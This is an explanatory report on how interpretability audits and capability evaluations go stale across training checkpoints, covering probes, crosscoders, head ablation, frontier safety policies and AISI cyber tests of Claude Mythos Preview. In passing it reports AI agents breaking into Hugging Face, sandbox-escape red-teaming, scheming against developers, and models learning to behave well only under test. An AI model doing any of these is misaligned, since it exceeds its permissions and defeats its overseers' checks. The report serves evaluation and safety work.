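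Results on attention heads apply to probes only by analogy, because a probe usually reads the residual stream rather than the output of a single head. If a new head writes the same information in the same direction before the layer the probe reads, the probe can keep working after the old head stops doing so. What the probe finds therefore depends on its layer. Pythia 1B's main head for subject-verb agreement was in layer 15 early in training and in layer 13 later, so a probe reading the residual stream after layer 14, at the token just before the verb, would have found little of the signal at first and much more at the end.

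A developer can check an old probe by testing it on labelled examples from the new checkpoint and comparing it with a new probe fitted to that checkpoint. If only the new probe works, the information is still present but the model represents it differently. If neither works, a simple classifier can no longer recover the information at that layer. The labels may also need updating, because the later model might recognise a prompt as a test when the early model did not, and the old label could then mark the probe's correct output as wrong.

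### Features that come and go while accuracy stays flat

Audits can also look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal vectors that ideally correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. If they train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, there is no built-in way to match the entries in one autoencoder's lists to those in another's.

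Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this problem with crosscoders, which build one list for several checkpoints at once. They ran the same text through each checkpoint $c$ and took its internal vector $\mathbf{x}_c$ for each token. The crosscoder computes a shared list of features $\mathbf{f}$ from these vectors, then uses it to reconstruct each of them:

$$
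\mathbf{f} = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,\mathbf{x}_c + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad
\hat{\mathbf{x}}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{c}
$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, using 400 million tokens of each model's own training data. They then asked which features helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. A feature's indirect effect is how much the wrong verb gains on the right one, in log probability, when the feature is set to zero. To compare checkpoints, they calculated each one's share of the feature's total effect:

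$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

If removing a feature has an effect of 0.6 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the second and 0.1 at the third, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the shares for some of Pythia's features after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
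|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion, then stayed stable. An audit at 4 billion tokens would have listed the feature for multi-word nouns, which had almost no effect by the end, and probably missed the one for prepositions. Most of the important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, so the list would have been partly right. But the stable accuracy would not have shown which of the listed features would stay important.

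The feature for "man" mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly mattered at 4 billion, and mattered again at 286 billion. A team that compared only the first two checkpoints would have concluded that the feature had permanently lost its importance. Features rarely regained importance this way, and those that did were often hard to interpret.

In BLOOM, the features most important for agreement overlapped more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially for languages in Latin script, although accuracy was similar. An English-only audit at 55 billion tokens would therefore have been a poorer guide to French or Spanish than the same audit at 341 billion.

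These shares are limited evidence of what persists. The formula uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would score 0.5 at both. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating each feature, and they acknowledge that labelling the features by hand was partly subjective. The reconstructions also raised the model's loss, usually by less than 0.2 nats but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

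A persistent feature also doesn't guarantee that an old probe will still work. The checkpoints share the feature's value but have separate decoders, so the feature can point in a different direction in each checkpoint's internal vectors. It would be useful to add a comparison of these directions to the method. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on one A100 chip takes about 6 hours for two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three, so it is practical for small models. They expect comparing many checkpoints to be difficult for models above 7 billion parameters.

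### Cheap signals and repeated ablation

A developer might hope to avoid a full audit by checking whether the old heads still attend to the same positions. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether this kind of signal tracks a head's causal importance during training. The study also tested the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a head's output varies in. The standard formula is

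$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the output in direction $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. Some researchers read a high ratio as a sign that the head's output depends on the text.

Xu took heads that ended training as previous-token or first-token heads and went back to earlier checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. At each checkpoint, Xu measured the heads' selectivity and participation ratio, then zeroed their outputs and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. This comparison is the "closure" test of the title. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations the result was from the random sets' average. Negative numbers for accuracy and positive numbers for loss mean more damage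 than that average.

| Model and training tokens | Final role of the heads | Selectivity | Participation ratio | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.5 billion | First-token | 1.0 | 10.5 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Previous-token | 74 | 32 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| OLMo, 2 billion | First-token | 0.6 | 11.4 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion | First-token | 29.6 | 37.9 | −6.1 | −0.1 |
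| OLMoE, 838 billion | First-token | 187 | 31.7 | −5.8 | −0.1 |

Pythia's previous-token heads already had a sharp attention pattern and a high participation ratio at 1 billion tokens, but removing them did no harm, possibly because the induction heads that use their output had not yet formed. In contrast, removing OLMo's first-token heads lowered accuracy well before they attended to the first token. In OLMoE, selectivity rose sixfold between the last two checkpoints while the effect of removal on accuracy hardly changed. The participation ratio did not predict the effect of removal either. It was 10.5 for the Pythia heads that did not matter at 0.5 billion tokens and 11.4 for the OLMo heads that did.

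Xu interprets the OLMo result to mean that the heads' function was present before their attention pattern. But ablation shows only that the heads matter, not what they do. They may have had a different function at 2 billion tokens and changed roles later, becoming first-token heads. The result also depends on using accuracy as the measure, since ablating these heads raised loss by only 0.4 standard deviations more than ablating random heads. On either interpretation, checking attention alone would have missed heads that the model was using.

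Whether a repeated ablation finds an effect can depend on the measure. In the finished Pythia, removing one group of nine heads reduced accuracy on natural text from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent, yet raised the loss by only 0.05 nats. The logit of the correct token fell by 3.00, which was 52.5 standard deviations from the random sets. Xu considers this logit the most stable measure and suggests that later layers partly compensated for the missing heads. However, if every token's logit fell by 3, the probabilities would not change. The gap between the correct token's logit and those of other tokens is therefore a safer measure than the correct token's logit alone.

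Effect sizes given in standard deviations can also mislead. Removing one group of heads from OLMo raised the loss on random tokens by 1.85 nats, and removing a different group raised the loss on natural text by 1.44 nats. These increases were 1.8 and 36.4 standard deviations above the average for randomly chosen sets of heads. The second figure is much larger because the random sets happened to give nearly identical results on natural text. A recheck should report the raw changes in loss too.

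Xu also tried to find circuits by grouping heads whose attention was sharply focused on the same examples. All four groups from Pythia and OLMo passed the ablation test, one of them only weakly, so an easily computed signal can suggest which heads to examine. In OLMoE, the grouping was well above chance, but removing the 22 heads it identified improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 nats on the texts used to find the group, compared with 0.08 for random heads. Groups found on random tokens also barely matched those found on natural text in the same model. Two audits that use different texts could therefore produce different lists of heads even if the model had not changed.

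The study did not follow induction heads across checkpoints in this way, but Xu's turnover study repeated ablations on them at an early and a final checkpoint. Its results for OLMoE are a worked example of a recheck.

### Rechecking OLMoE

Suppose a team audited OLMoE after 20 billion training tokens, when it had five induction heads, and now has the final pretraining checkpoint, at about 5.1 trillion tokens. The team should first rescreen all 256 heads with the same test sequences and cut-offs. If they measured only the original five, they would see that three were no longer induction heads but would miss the two that had become induction heads since the audit.

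An audit also needs more than one screen. In Pythia 1B, Xu found no overlap between the heads that passed an induction screen and those that passed a previous-token screen, yet removing either set eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy on the induction test. In OLMoE, neither screen would reveal the importance of L3·H15, a duplicate-token head. The team can find such heads by removing each head in turn. With 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, this requires processing about 131 million tokens, less than 0.003 per cent of the number used to train OLMoE. The team should also remove suspected groups together, in case some heads compensate when others are removed.

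The next step is to repeat the causal test on the old list, the new list and the heads that dropped out, and to compare each result with that for random heads from the same layers. Removing OLMoE's eight strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.80 to 0.30 per cent, but removing matched random heads reduced it to 1.30 per cent, so most of the loss was not specific to the previous-token heads.

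Five random sets are too few for this comparison. If the suspected heads were no different from random ones, ablating them would still do the most damage of the six sets one time in six. With 99 random sets, the chance would be one in a hundred, and the extra runs would need only about 51 million tokens.

The team can then compare the two lists. It needs to follow up separately on each head that dropped off the list, because L6·H1 still contributes to induction in the finished model while L10·H2 hardly does.

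If the original report described the algorithm, the team should retest the connections with path patching. They should also use prompts on which copying and memory give different answers, as in the Flip test on the small transformers.

Finally, they should **record the checkpoint for each claim**. The entries below come from Xu's measurements.

| Claim | 20 billion tokens | 5.1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
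| OLMoE completes pairs in random text | Yes, in at least 10.3 per cent of cases | Yes, in 4.8 per cent |
| L6·H1 attends like an induction head | Yes, selectivity 156 | No, selectivity 1 |
| L6·H1 contributes to induction | Tested only in a group, which did contribute | Yes, 3.1 points |
| L10·H2 contributes to induction | Tested only in a group, which did contribute | Little or nothing, 0.3 points |
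| L9·H8 passes the induction screen | No, selectivity 25 | Yes, selectivity 165 |
| Induction relies on pointer arithmetic | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column applies only to the model at the end of pretraining, and even a short further stage can change the results. A brief final stage on curated data greatly reduced OLMo-2-1B's reliance on its circuit for choosing between two names, but switching between two sets of web text left Xu's GPT-2-style model with the same induction heads. If the developer fine-tunes OLMoE or trains it with RL before release, the table needs another column, measured on the released weights.

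## Capability evaluations run before training ends

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, without examining the heads or features responsible. Like an interpretability audit, it describes a single checkpoint. Developers and outside evaluators now often test models that will keep changing, so they must decide how long a score stays valid.

### Why test an unfinished model

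New capabilities and risks can appear while a developer is still building a model, which is the basic reason the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives for evaluating models during training. A model can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, because how secure a sandbox is depends on what the model inside it can do at that point in training.

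Test results can also determine whether training may continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, and during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified those safeguards, so it has to test for that threshold before training ends.

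OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in August that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it was. OpenAI attributes the new rating to further evidence and evaluations. Astra did not necessarily improve in between, since more thorough testing can reveal abilities a model already had.

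Outside evaluators have another reason to look at earlier checkpoints. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that tests of the final checkpoint cannot adequately assess scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. It proposes that outsiders also examine intermediate checkpoints, the reward signals and records of what the model did during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a move in this direction. METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest RL run, one of alignment and one of monitoring. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers.

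### When current rules call for a new test

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to monitor fine-tuning (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation.

If a model's size and training methods stay fixed, compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. If Anthropic had tested such a model at 1 trillion tokens, the fourfold rule would next have required tests at 4 trillion and 16 trillion. A capability that appeared at 5 trillion could have gone unnoticed for most of the run, unless the three-month rule had required an earlier test.

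The 2024 version replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing comprehensively and improving their methods.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets no timetable for tests during training. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and certain models in internal use. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, the 30-day deadline for this analysis starts only when Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research.

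OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, mainly ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents even if only for internal use, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, the company selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

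OpenAI's framework also says that a fine-tuned version of a model found to be below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the original test found most of what the model could do, but the framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability.

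The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring tests during training. Developers that sign the code agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define, for example by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, and to carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the code, says that risk assessment "may take place" during development and that covered models undergo a suite of evaluations before deployment.

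None of these three sets of rules requires testing after a fixed number of training steps or tokens. The developer chooses the interval, so it matters which mistakes the schedule is meant to prevent.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The results show how a model's score can become outdated while its name stays the same. They don't come from the middle of pretraining, since Anthropic had already announced the model when the first results came out.

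One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the April checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

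*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI tested in May, finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The success rate on "The Last Ones" doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to rule out chance. Fisher's exact test asks how often a difference this large would occur if the two checkpoints were equally capable. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the successes had fallen at random, the probability that exactly three would belong to the earlier checkpoint is

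$$P(3) = \frac{\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{9}} \approx 0.15$$

Adding the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven, in either direction, gives 0.37. Equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Against the April checkpoint's 3 successes, the May checkpoint would have needed at least 9 successes out of 10 to bring this probability below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

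The checkpoints may still have differed in ability. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier checkpoint and from 26 to 88 per cent for the later, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or none. The "Cooling Tower" results also suggest improvement, although three successes in ten attempts against none in ten would give a p-value of 0.21. If the true success rates on "The Last Ones" were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

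Counting completed steps would give more information about each attempt, because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 3. The April checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

A fair comparison also needs equal test conditions, and the published success rates do not show that the conditions matched. The token limit matters especially. Willison (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the software writer Drew Breunig noticed that AISI's April results improved as the evaluators used more tokens. A higher limit in May could have raised the score without any change in the weights, as could better tools or instructions.

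These results do not show that a circuit changed between the checkpoints. The later checkpoint may have used the same mechanisms more reliably or acquired new ones, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

### Testing before a capability appears

The simplest error is to find that a model cannot do something partway through training and still rely on that finding after the model has learned to do it. In the OLMo-2-7B experiment on invented words, accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. An evaluator who tested the model only at 1 trillion would have reported that it lacked the ability.

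A model can also score zero on an ability it already has. A model that succeeds on a quarter of attempts will fail all ten attempts in about one evaluation in 18. After ten failures in ten attempts, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is still 26 per cent.

Long tasks make this worse because a model has to get every step right. If a task has 32 equally difficult steps, and success on each is independent of the others, the chance of finishing is the single-step success rate raised to the 32nd power.

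| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 52 per cent |

On this simple model, per-step reliability would need to rise only from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent for completions to increase from 3 to 6 in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the example shows how steady improvement can look like a capability appearing suddenly. Evaluators can detect the improvement earlier if they score individual steps or include shorter versions of the task.

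To avoid this error, developers should repeat the test until the weights stop changing, and test more often as the model nears a threshold. They should test again after each stage of training and after any large change in tools or token budget. They must run the final test on the version they intend to release.

AISI's estimates give some idea of suitable intervals between evaluations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI put the doubling time of cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. At the faster rate, capability grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. These figures compare successive models, so they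 are no guide to when an ability will appear within one training run, but they suggest that a six-month-old negative result deserves little confidence.

### Testing at a temporary peak

A test can also fall on a checkpoint where the model performs unusually well or badly. The small Omniglot transformers gained in-context learning and then lost it. OLMo 3's score on the sums with misleading answers fell to zero at one checkpoint and had recovered by the next. Testing only at the low checkpoint would have suggested that the model could not do the task.

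Part of the variation between checkpoints is sampling error. If a model answers 70 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the next checkpoint scores 72 per cent and the two checkpoints answered separate samples of questions, their scores differ by only about one standard error of the difference. When both answer the same questions, evaluators can count just the answers that changed between right and wrong. Suppose the later checkpoint gained 50 correct answers and lost 30. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time.

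Even this comparison shows only that these two checkpoints differ, because small changes in the weights can move a score up and down without any lasting trend. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the spread of scores between different models (the signal) with the variation between late checkpoints of one training run (the noise). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the signal-to-noise ratio was 1.2 when they scored whether the final answer was right, and 7.0 when they scored how much probability the model gave to the text of a correct solution. On the programming test MBPP, the same change raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

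A ratio of 1.2 means that neighbouring checkpoints of one model vary almost as much as different models do, so a single accuracy score on such a test is weak evidence of whether training is improving the model. The probability measure is steadier because it reflects small changes that do not alter the final answer. But it does not show whether the model can complete the task by itself, so a capability evaluation needs both measures.

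The checkpoint that scores best before fine-tuning can also perform worse than an earlier one afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the extra pretraining had improved the base model.

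Springer and colleagues argue that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to later changes. In smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can disturb more of what a heavily trained model has learned. This differs from the loss of in-context learning in the Omniglot models, because here the ability was still present when pretraining ended.

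The right way to catch peaks and troughs is to run several tests around each important decision. An evaluator might test five neighbouring checkpoints and report every score, along with the average. The highest score matters most when testing for a dangerous ability, provided the evaluator has reproduced it to rule out luck, while the lowest matters most when testing whether the model reliably follows a safety instruction. To detect the effect that Springer and colleagues found, the developer also has to fine-tune several pretraining checkpoints in the same way and compare the results.

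### A steady score with a changing strategy

A third error is harder to notice because accuracy stays the same. A model may reach correct answers through different mechanisms at two checkpoints, and an evaluator may assume that both checkpoints will behave the same way in new situations.

Prompts with altered labels, such as the swapped film-review labels in the OLMo 3 and Apertus tests, can show whether a model follows the examples in the prompt or relies on the usual meaning of the words. The table shows how a model using each strategy would label an enthusiastic review.

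| Labels in the examples | Follows the examples | Relies on usual meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: good reviews are "positive" | positive | positive |
| Arbitrary: good reviews are "foo", bad ones "bar" | foo | has to guess |
| Flipped: good reviews are "negative" | negative | positive |

Only the last two rows distinguish the strategies. A model might pass the arbitrary test but still give the usual answer on the flipped test, as the Omniglot transformers did while both strategies were available to them.

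Wei and colleagues (2023) tested finished language models with flipped labels and with arbitrary labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels, while large ones could follow them even when they contradicted what the models had learned in training. Instruction tuning improved the models' use of arbitrary labels but strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. A flipped-label result from before instruction tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

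Comparing models of different sizes does not show what happens within one training run. The best evidence about changes within a run is the repeated switching in OLMo 3 and Apertus. An evaluator who ran only the ordinary version of the tasks would not have noticed it.

Dangerous-capability tests could use the same idea. A model may solve a hacking exercise by recalling a memorized published solution or by finding the flaw itself. An evaluator could change the exercise so that the published solution fails but an equally difficult one works. If the score on the changed version rises while the score on the original stays level, the model has become more capable in a way that the original test did not detect.

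The developer should run these conflict tests at every checkpoint where it runs the ordinary test, because a steady ordinary score does not show when they are needed. The conflict tests do not identify the heads or the algorithm involved, but if their results change, the developer can look for the cause in the model's internals.

### How much fading matters

One objection is that large models mostly gain abilities as training continues, so evaluators should worry about abilities that appear late and largely ignore those that might fade. Much of the evidence supports this. The OLMo-2 models could copy a repeated label at every checkpoint tested, and Pythia models rarely lost much performance on simple tasks they had learned. AISI's results for cyber capabilities also show an upward trend. Missing a late capability can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, whereas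 detecting a dangerous ability that later fades usually makes the developer too cautious.

Most of the testing budget for dangerous capabilities should go to checking for abilities that emerge late in training. But a test run during a temporary drop can still mislead, as the swings in OLMo 3 show. A low score also does not prove that the ability is permanently lost, because better prompts or a little fine-tuning may bring it back.

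The argument is weaker for properties that a developer wants a model to keep. A company may rely on a model to follow instructions in its prompt even when they conflict with patterns learned in training. If the model passes an early test of this, but later training makes it rely more on what it memorized, the safeguard fails even as general capability keeps rising. Developers should retest such properties as often as they retest dangerous abilities.

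### Frequent tests can lose their value

Testing many checkpoints creates its own problem if the developer uses the results to steer training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises this concern about the Claude 4 system card, which describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. If a developer continues training until most of the tests pass and then releases that checkpoint, the released model is certain to pass most of them, so the result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

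Testing many checkpoints can let a faulty model pass by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of situations, and a test consists of 100 independent trials with no failures allowed. The model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints that all have the same fault, the chance that at least one passes is 62 per cent. A developer that released the passing checkpoint would be releasing a model no better than the rest.

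Training against the tests can do more harm than using them to choose a checkpoint, because the model may learn to behave well only in the test situations. The developer can limit both problems by keeping a separate set of tests that nobody uses to guide training or choose a checkpoint, and running it once on the release candidate. If the model fails and the developer trains it further in response, those tests have become part of the training process, and the next candidate needs new ones.
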